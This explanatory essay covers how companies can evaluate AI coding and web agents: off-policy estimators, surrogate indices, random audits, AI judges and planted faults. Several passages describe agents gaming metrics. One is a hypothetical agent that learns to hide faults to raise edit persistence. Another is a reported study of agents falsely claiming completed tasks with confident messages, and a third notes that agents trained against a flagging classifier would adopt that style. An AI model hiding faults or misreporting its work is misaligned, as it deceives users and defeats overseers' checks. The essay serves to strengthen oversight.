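The basic estimate depends heavily on how many of the rare sessions the log happens to contain. If the old version had by chance asked in 110 of the 1,000 sessions, with the same acceptance rates, the weights would add to 1,044 and estimated acceptance would be 72.6%. The self-normalized estimate, Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ, divides by the total weight instead of the number of sessions, and would give 69.5%. In this example it reduces the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 2.6, but adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

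A company could also train a model to predict the outcome of each action, but the predictions may be wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combines the two approaches:

V = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here q(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a, and q(x, π) is the average prediction over the actions the new version would take. The second term uses the logged outcomes to correct the predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 90% acceptance after a question and correctly predicts 80% after acting. Its prediction for the new version is 85%. In the 100 logged sessions with a question, there were 30 fewer acceptances than the model predicted. Each of these sessions is weighted by five, so the correction is −150 out of 1,000, or −15 percentage points. The estimate is again 70%.

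If the predictions are right but the probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the weights hardly affect the estimate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, but it can be biased if both are wrong.

### What has to be in the log

Weighting gives no information about an action the old version never took. Suppose the old version always acted, and the new one would ask 99% of the time. Every logged session then has a weight of 0.01. The basic estimate of acceptance is 0.8%, which is obviously wrong. The self-normalized estimate is a plausible 80%, but it is based only on sessions where the old version acted. The average weight can be used to detect the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.01.

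This weakness becomes more serious when a company searches for the version with the highest estimate. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that searching on the self-normalized estimate can favour versions that move their probability away from the logged data. Dividing by a smaller total weight raises the estimate without any evidence that the version is better. Because the search optimizes the off-policy estimate, the company needs fresh sessions to check the winner.

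The logged probabilities must also be correct. If the log listed the old version's chance of asking as 20% instead of 10%, the weights would be 2.5 and 0.625, and estimated acceptance would be 60%. The average weight would be 0.81, which is another warning sign. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these estimators on advertising logs, recommends checks that can detect some such errors.

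Finally, the log has to contain whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose half of all requests are vague, and users accept 60% of the work on vague requests and 80% on clear ones, whether or not the agent asks a question. The old version asks on 18% of vague requests and 2% of clear ones, but the company records only the overall rate of 10%. Weighting by the overall rate would give an estimate that asking half the time lowers acceptance from 70% to about 66%, although asking has no effect. The company could prevent this error by recording the probability of asking, 18% or 2%, when the agent makes each choice.

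Even with a perfect log, uneven weights make the estimate less precise, as if it came from fewer sessions. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², approximates that smaller number. In the first example it is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²), or about 360, so the 1,000 logged sessions give roughly the same precision as 360 sessions with the new version. If the old version had asked only 1% of the time, the effective sample size would be about 40. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows a statistician's advice to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. This limit is very lenient for a small log, since 1% of 1,000 sessions is only ten.

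### Why long sessions are hard

An agent makes many choices in a session, and the session's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new version is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 logged steps, the session's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

For example, suppose sessions last 100 steps, and at every step the old version takes the standard action 90% of the time and the new version takes it 99% of the time. About 37% of the new version's sessions would consist entirely of standard actions. Only about one in 38,000 of the old version's sessions would, so a log of 1,000 sessions probably contains none. A typical logged session has ten non-standard actions, each with a ratio of 0.1, and the session as a whole has a weight of about half a millionth. The estimate will usually be close to zero, unless the log contains a rare session with an enormous weight,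 which then dominates it.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. It replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach each state. This works well if states recur, as they do in a small game. But a coding agent's state includes the whole codebase and conversation, so two sessions hardly ever share one. Another method weights the reward at each step only by the ratios for choices made up to that point. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always reduce the variance. This method also can't help much when the only outcome arrives at the end of the session, because every choice comes before it. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*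 (2025), no method can avoid the exponential growth in general without further assumptions.

One practical option is to evaluate a single decision instead of every word the agent writes. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action and leaves the language model unchanged. The ask-or-act example does the same. This works only if the rest of the session unfolds as it would have under the old version. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) makes this point about agents that can load a "skill", a package of instructions for some kind of task. The logs must cover both loading the skill and leaving it out, and the agent's later behaviour must follow the policy that the evaluation assumes. A company can therefore use old logs this way to evaluate a new threshold for asking questions, but not a new set of weights, because new weights also change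 every later step.

### Results for language models and agents

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a deployed agent in this limited way. The agent, a health coach, chose at each turn whether to use a tool, such as a web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Always using a tool scored 0.304 and never using one scored 0.044 on a total that combined users' ratings, tool success and engagement, with weights that depended on the user's health literacy. On an unweighted score without the ratings, always using a tool scored 0.229 and never using one scored 0.328, so the better policy depended on the outcome measured, as it did with asking and acting.

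Always using a tool also seemed to harm users who had low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities. But the study had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so each group was very small. Ozolcer and Bae also had to estimate the coach's probabilities afterwards from its choices. They treat each turn separately and don't claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation.

Weighting whole responses works much less well. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 real prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the true outcome. Self-normalized weighting of one version's responses put pairs of versions in the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. One of the five was a clone of the logged version, with the same model and prompt, so its effective sample should have been close to 100% of the log, but it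 was only 26%. They suspect that the probabilities they recomputed later didn't match those from when the responses were generated, because of differences in how the software split up the text or randomness in the provider's system.

They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80% for every version, but accuracy only reached 47%. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but doesn't add the missing responses. For every version except the clone, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a type that the new version would typically write. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't guarantee that the log covers what the new version does.

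A simpler method did far better, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan had each version write new responses, scored them with a cheap language model, and corrected those scores using a sample of GPT-5's. The best doubly robust estimate, which also used new responses, did no better. Chatbot developers therefore have little reason to rely on old logs, because new responses cost so little. New sessions cost more for an agent, which needs a working copy of the software it acts on and somebody to answer its questions.

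*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with a language model's scores for the new version's responses, then corrects them using human judgements of an older version's responses. Old responses count for more if they are close in meaning to the new ones, as measured by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text). The method doesn't use probabilities. On two public collections of human preferences, its average error in estimating a version's win rate ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with 7 to 13 points for a doubly robust estimate.

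This is progress, but the method assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. Hidden faults are likely to violate that assumption. Code that applies a discount once and code that applies it twice may differ by a single line, so their embeddings would be almost the same. Xiang and colleagues also leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) evaluate multi-step agents by simulation in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They train a model on old sessions to simulate the environment, let the new agent act in the simulation, and use another part of the model to predict its reward. They tested this on four benchmarks, including WebShop, where the probability ratios for whole sessions spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They measured how well each method ranked versions of an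 agent by real performance, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. The simulation averaged 0.82, compared with −0.61 for inverse probability weighting and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimate.

Most of these rankings involved only five versions, which differed in whether the agent took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions at random. Telling a competent agent from a random one is much easier than distinguishing two releases made a week apart. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also caution that a correct ranking doesn't make the estimated scores accurate. They suggest using the simulation to narrow the candidates, then running the best or closest ones for real.

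### Predicting long-run outcomes with a surrogate index

All these methods need an outcome, and the most useful outcomes often arrive too late. If a company wants to know whether a feature still works at the end of the quarter, last week's sessions can't tell it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, fill the gap with a prediction. From older data that contain both early signals S and the long-run outcome Y, they estimate

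index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average long-run outcome for people with early signals s and background characteristics x. In a new experiment, researchers compute the index for everyone and compare its average between the groups.

The difference equals the long-run effect under three assumptions. First, assignment to the groups must be as good as random once researchers allow for background characteristics. Second, under an assumption called surrogacy, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the long-run outcome once the early signals and those characteristics are known. Third, the relationship between the signals and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

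The index can estimate long-term effects accurately. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues used data from the first six quarters to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. Their estimate was close to the effect measured over the full nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index accurately estimated the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, whereas targeting by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy. Netflix checked an index on 200 A/B tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time, but that the precision for launch decisions was 79%. So the later data would not have supported about a fifth of the launches chosen from the early data.

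*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. Changes to content quality were one of the exceptions. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, including one that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An AI company that trains an agent to please users should probably give this exception more weight than the general rule.

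### When the early signal becomes the target

Suppose that in a company's old data, the feature works at the end of the quarter in 90% of sessions whose edits are still in place after a week, and in 50% of the others. The old agent's edits last a week in 80% of sessions, so its index is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The company then trains on edit persistence, which rises to 90%, and the index rises to 86%. But if the agent has partly learned to hide faults, perhaps only 80% of the lasting edits now work. The feature then works in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%, of sessions, five points lower than before training, even though the index rose by four.

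Surrogacy fails here because two sessions with the same edit persistence have different expected outcomes if different versions wrote the code. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of what they call "metric gaming". Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but a company that sends users a notification every seven days breaks that link.

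Athey and colleagues recommend combining several signals, such as clicks and time spent on the website, because a treatment that inflates one may not affect another. Combining acceptance, edit persistence and complaints would help less, because all three depend on what the user notices.

An index can mislead even if nobody has optimized for it. Enthusiastic users may both accept more edits and stay longer, so the old data would exaggerate how much accepting an extra edit improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden common causes like enthusiasm can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

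The company can't detect any of this without the long-run outcome for the new version. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. The workshop participants also concluded that a company can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments.

A company that can't wait that long can still check part of the prediction. Landesberg and Narayan treat their cheap scorer as an early signal, and recommend getting 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new version to check whether the old correction still holds. It held for three of their four new versions. For the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In the edit persistence example, auditors who could already recognize the faults would need to check about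 200 lasting edits. They would expect 180 to work but find about 160, a gap of roughly 3.5 standard errors.

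## Checking the signal against audited sessions

Auditing 200 lasting edits can expose a failing prediction only if the company picks the edits fairly and its auditors recognize the faults. The same conditions apply to checking any usage signal. For each version of the agent, the company draws sessions at random, finds out what happened in each, and compares the outcomes with users' reactions to recalculate the signal's sensitivity and precision.

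### Why the sample has to be random

Most teams would rather read the sessions that users rejected, because those contain more failures per hour of reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, users rejected 180 before training, and 95 of those had failed. In case B, they rejected 108, of which 24 had failed. A team that audited all the rejected sessions and no others would report that failures had fallen by 75%, from 95 to 24, although the total had risen from 150 to 160. It would also calculate a sensitivity of 100% both times, because every failure it knew about came from a rejected session.

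Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. The scan caught 50 of the 55 known cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the people who had biopsies are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

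This correction is unreliable when auditors check few unflagged cases. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. A company in case A that audited all the rejected sessions and 40 of the accepted ones would expect to find about two failures among the 40. It would estimate the sensitivity of rejection at 39% if it found one failure, 24% if it found two, and 17% if it found three. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 60 failures, enough to estimate the sensitivity at 23% with a standard error of about five points.

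Auditors also need to establish the true outcome without relying on the user's reaction. For the online shop, that means applying a discount code, reloading the page and checking the total, preferably before reading the agent's summary. Automatic tests take less work, but they can count successes as failures. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert labels for over 1,300 sessions by web-browsing agents, found that rule-based checks tended to reject many valid sessions.

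### Combining audits with a cheap signal

Audits are expensive and user reactions cost almost nothing, so a company would like to use both. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) adapted from survey sampling, uses a small audited sample to correct a cheap prediction. If a rejection counts as a prediction of failure, the estimate is

failure rate = F − (f − Y)

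where F is the share of all other sessions that users rejected, f is the share of audited sessions that they rejected, and Y is the share of audited sessions that failed. The term in brackets is the signal's average error.

Users reject 10.8% of sessions in both case A and case B. Audits would show that rejections overstate the failure rate by 4.8 percentage points in case A, for a corrected rate of 6%, and understate it by 5.2 points in case B, for a corrected rate of 16%. The method does not assume that the signal is any good, but the audited sessions must come from the same population as the rest, so a correction calculated for last month's version may be wrong for this month's.

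A poor signal doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make it less precise than the audits alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the condition: this happens when the variance of the prediction is more than twice its covariance with the outcome. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem by adding a weight λ:

failure rate = Y + λ(F − f)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the signal. The best value is the covariance of signal and outcome divided by the variance of the signal, with a small adjustment for the size of the audited sample. In the example, it is about 0.46 before training. If users happened to reject 20% of the audited sessions and 18% of the rest, the audited sample probably contains too many failures. The formula then lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.46 × 2 percentage points, or about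 0.9 points.

With the best λ and far more unaudited sessions than audited ones, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from audits alone, where ρ is the correlation between the signal and the true outcome. The table assumes 1,000 audits per version and a practically unlimited number of unaudited sessions.

| | Before training | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
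| True failure rate | 15% | 6% | 16% |
| Standard error, audits alone (points) | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Standard error, λ = 1 (points) | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| Standard error, best λ (points) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| ρ² | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0035 |
| Audits the signal saves, per 1,000 | about 250 | about 10 | 3 or 4 |

Before training, 750 audits combined with user reactions give as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 1,000 audits alone. After training, the reactions barely reduce the number of audits needed in either case. The company can still measure the failure rate, but nearly all the precision has to come from audits.

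The share of audits saved is therefore a reasonable measure of a signal's diagnostic value, and it converts directly into money. There is a precedent in machine translation, where *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) ranks automatic quality metrics by the proportion of human ratings each would save when comparing two translation systems. A metric that scores 0.4 saves about 40% of the ratings.

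Like precision, the squared correlation (ρ²) depends on how common failure is. If users complain after 60% of failures and 10% of successes, ρ² falls from 0.18 to 0.05 when the agent improves from 100 failures per 1,000 sessions to 20. Squaring also discards the correlation's sign, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a signal that users give mostly after failures can score as well as one they give mostly after successes. A company should therefore report ρ² alongside sensitivity and specificity.

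### How many sessions to audit

Auditing 100 sessions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. In *ANCHOR* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen sessions that an automatic verifier had already judged, and agreed with the verifier on 87. The 95% confidence interval for the verifier's accuracy was 79.0% to 92.2%.

To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ in two versions, a company needs about

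n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

audits of each. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling a 5% rate of hidden failures from a 10% rate takes about 430 audits per version. Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700.

An audit that finds no failures also doesn't rule out a large number of them. If 1% of sessions fail, the chance that 300 random audits find no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 audits with no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%, which would be almost 10,000 failures in a million sessions.

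A company that ships a new version every five hours would need around 750,000 audits a year to give each version 430. It could more realistically audit 430 sessions a week, spread across about 34 versions. That should reveal a gradual rise in hidden failures, but a single bad version would get only about 13 audits and could easily be missed.

A company can estimate rare, severe failures better by auditing a larger share of risky sessions. Suppose an agent made payments or deleted data in 2,000 of 100,000 sessions. If 2% of those 2,000 went badly wrong, along with one in 10,000 of the others, there were about 50 severe failures in total. A simple random sample of 1,000 sessions would find at least one less than half the time. If the company instead audits 500 sessions from each group, it will find about ten severe failures in the risky group. Each audited session there represents four, so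 the company would estimate about 40 severe failures in that group.

Severe failures are harder to estimate in the other 98,000 sessions. With 500 of them audited, each audited session represents 196, so finding one severe failure would raise the estimated total from 40 to 236. Even if the audits found none, there could still be nearly 600 in this group. Stratified sampling (drawing separately from each group) lets the company audit more of the sessions where it already expects failures. It should group sessions using records of what the agent did, since grouping by complaints or the agent's own report would miss the same failures those signals miss. It should also keep auditing ordinary sessions, where unexpected kinds of failure would turn up.

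### How reliable are human reviewers?

All of these calculations treat the auditor's verdict as the truth. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 sessions of agents operating phone apps. Two students judging the same session agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

Microsoft researchers found weaker agreement on web tasks in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They hired reviewers to judge 106 sessions, and the reviewers' agreement on outcomes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then showed the reviewers an AI verifier's verdicts and reasoning. Reviewers changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had pointed out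 something they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to it, but the direction of the changes suggests that unaided reviewers overlook a fair number of failures.

People also disagree about what counts as success. If a user asks an agent to book a table through one website and it uses another, Rosset and colleagues would generally accept the booking, but other reviewers might not. When Rosset's team re-examined 30 sessions that experts had labelled successful for *AgentRewardBench*, they judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines. A company that changes its guidelines between two audits could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

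Reviewers' errors also increase the number of audits needed. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of failures and wrongly mark 3% of good sessions as failures. True failure rates of 5% and 10% would then be measured as 6.9% and 10.7%. Because the gap is smaller, the company needs about 840 audits per version to detect it, instead of 430.

### AI judges as auditors

Given these costs, many companies will want a language model to judge the audited sessions. For hidden failures, the most important measure of a judge is how often it passes a session that failed. Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two earlier judges of web sessions. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested its own verifier, which inspects the application before deciding what to check, and a judge based on a vision-language model.

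| Judge | Sessions | Failed sessions it passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Two sets of web tasks | 45% and 60% |
| WebJudge | The same two sets | 22% and 40% |
| Universal Verifier | The same two sets | 1% and 8% |
| Vision-language judge | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) | 15.4% |
| Vision-language judge | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 27.9% |
| VeriCUA | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) | 7.7% |

The Universal Verifier writes specific criteria for each task before seeing the session, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Giving the older judges the same underlying model closed only part of the gap. But the verifier is strict, and it also marked as failures about a third of the sessions that people considered successful. At the error rates from the second set, an agent that failed 5% of the time would appear to fail 34% of the time.

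In other studies, judges range from excellent to nearly useless. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge working through detailed criteria agreed with humans on 96% of 941 individual decisions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on simple checks of coding agents, such as which files they had read, but judges struggled to tell from a long log whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout.

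*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models on the failure that matters most here, in which a customer-service agent says it has completed a task but the database shows that it hasn't. Each judge's score was the chance that it found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None scored above 0.65 with any prompt, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. They tended to believe confident closing messages, as users do. These judges were older models, so current ones may do better.

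A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could send 10% of sessions to human reviewers, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Such a classifier would be useful for choosing extra sessions to audit, but it couldn't replace the random sample. It worked much worse on another type of customer service, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its classification in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. An agent trained to avoid being flagged would probably learn that style.

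### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five language models two different prompts. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers measured how often judges were wrong together. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation r, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With r at 0.21, ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each more than 90% accurate on one dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss. Neither result comes from agent sessions, where the correlations could be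 higher or lower.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent is worse for an audit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have chosen the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If neither the agent nor the judge considers reloading the checkout page, the audit misses the double discount.

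It is safer to use an AI judge as the automated signal in prediction-powered inference, with people auditing a random sample to correct it. Based on the error rates in Rosset and colleagues, the Universal Verifier's ρ² would be roughly 0.45 on one set of sessions and 0.35 on the other. It would therefore save more than a third of the human audits, compared with about 1% or less for user rejections after training. Such savings may be limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof that no correction method can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

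### Sessions that nobody may read

Random sampling also works only if the company may open any session it draws. Agents handle private code, customer records and emails, and some customers won't let the company's staff read them. If 5% of sessions fail among the 70% that reviewers may open, and 10% fail among the rest, the audit's estimate will be about 5% however large the sample, when the true rate is 6.5%.

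A company can get some information from closed sessions by running checks inside the customer's own systems and collecting only totals. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) did something similar on a small scale. Its 74 transcripts of coding agents at work contained personal data, so the study extracted only counts of how often safety checks had run and blocked a command. Counts can reveal a sudden change, but they can't show whether a particular piece of work was right. To estimate how often work fails, the company could ask some of these customers to audit a random sample of sessions themselves and report how many failed.

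### When audit results enter the reward

Audited sessions make much better training data than clicks, so the company will be tempted to train on them. This can work well. When Wang and colleagues used several AI judges to reward a phone agent, those whose verdicts more closely matched people's generally produced better agents.

But auditors miss some failures too, and training on their verdicts, like training on users' reactions, mainly removes the failures that the signal catches. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sessions fail and auditors catch 80 of them. If training then prevents 72 of those 80 failures and none of the 20 that auditors miss, the audited failure rate falls from 8% to 0.8%, while the true rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The agent is much better, but auditors now catch only 8 of its 28 remaining failures, compared with 80 of 100 before.

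Drawing new sessions for the next audit won't reveal the kinds of failure that auditors overlook. The company therefore needs to keep some audits out of training and have different people do them using different methods, such as checking the shop's accounts instead of reading its code.

The same care applies to a judge that the company has trained on audited sessions. If the judge has memorized the right verdicts for those sessions, it will make no errors on them, and a correction calculated from them will be close to zero. The judge's errors on all other sessions will then stay in the estimate. For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the prediction rule to be independent of the audited data.

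### Planting known failures

A random audit can't measure how many failures the auditors miss. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, because real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener could miss them for years without anyone finding out. Many airports therefore measure misses by projecting recorded X-ray images of such items onto images of passengers' bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Many countries require this practice, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much.

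A company could measure how many failures its reviewers catch by copying 50 finished sessions that passed a thorough check, breaking the work in each copy and adding the copies to the reviewers' queue without telling them. For example, the company might make a checkout apply the discount twice. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. If they also find failures in 4% of real sessions and raise no false alarms, the true failure rate is probably around 5%. Repeating the test with sessions from each major version of the agent would show whether reviewers are getting worse at noticing faults in its work.

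Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested an AI auditor this way. The auditor looked for outdated statements in a software repository's documentation. The test included 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted ones, and hid which files had changed so that the auditor couldn't use the edit history to find the planted ones. At least 93% of what the auditor reported was correct, but a single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of the known outdated statements. Someone who read only its reports would have thought it very reliable.

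Planted failures can overstate an auditor's ability. An earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 real errors, so those 22 were probably easier than average for another AI to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected threats look unrealistic, and a reviewer who can recognize planted failures will score better on them than on real ones. People can also plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. A company can reduce this problem by copying faults that were discovered late, such as one a customer's accountant found after reviewers had passed the session.

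The same method could test users' reactions, but a company shouldn't put broken code into its customers' products. It could instead pay developers to work with the agent on a practice project, warn them that some of the work may contain deliberate faults, and count how many faults they accept. The warning would make them more careful than usual, so the share of faults they accept would probably underestimate the share that ordinary users miss.
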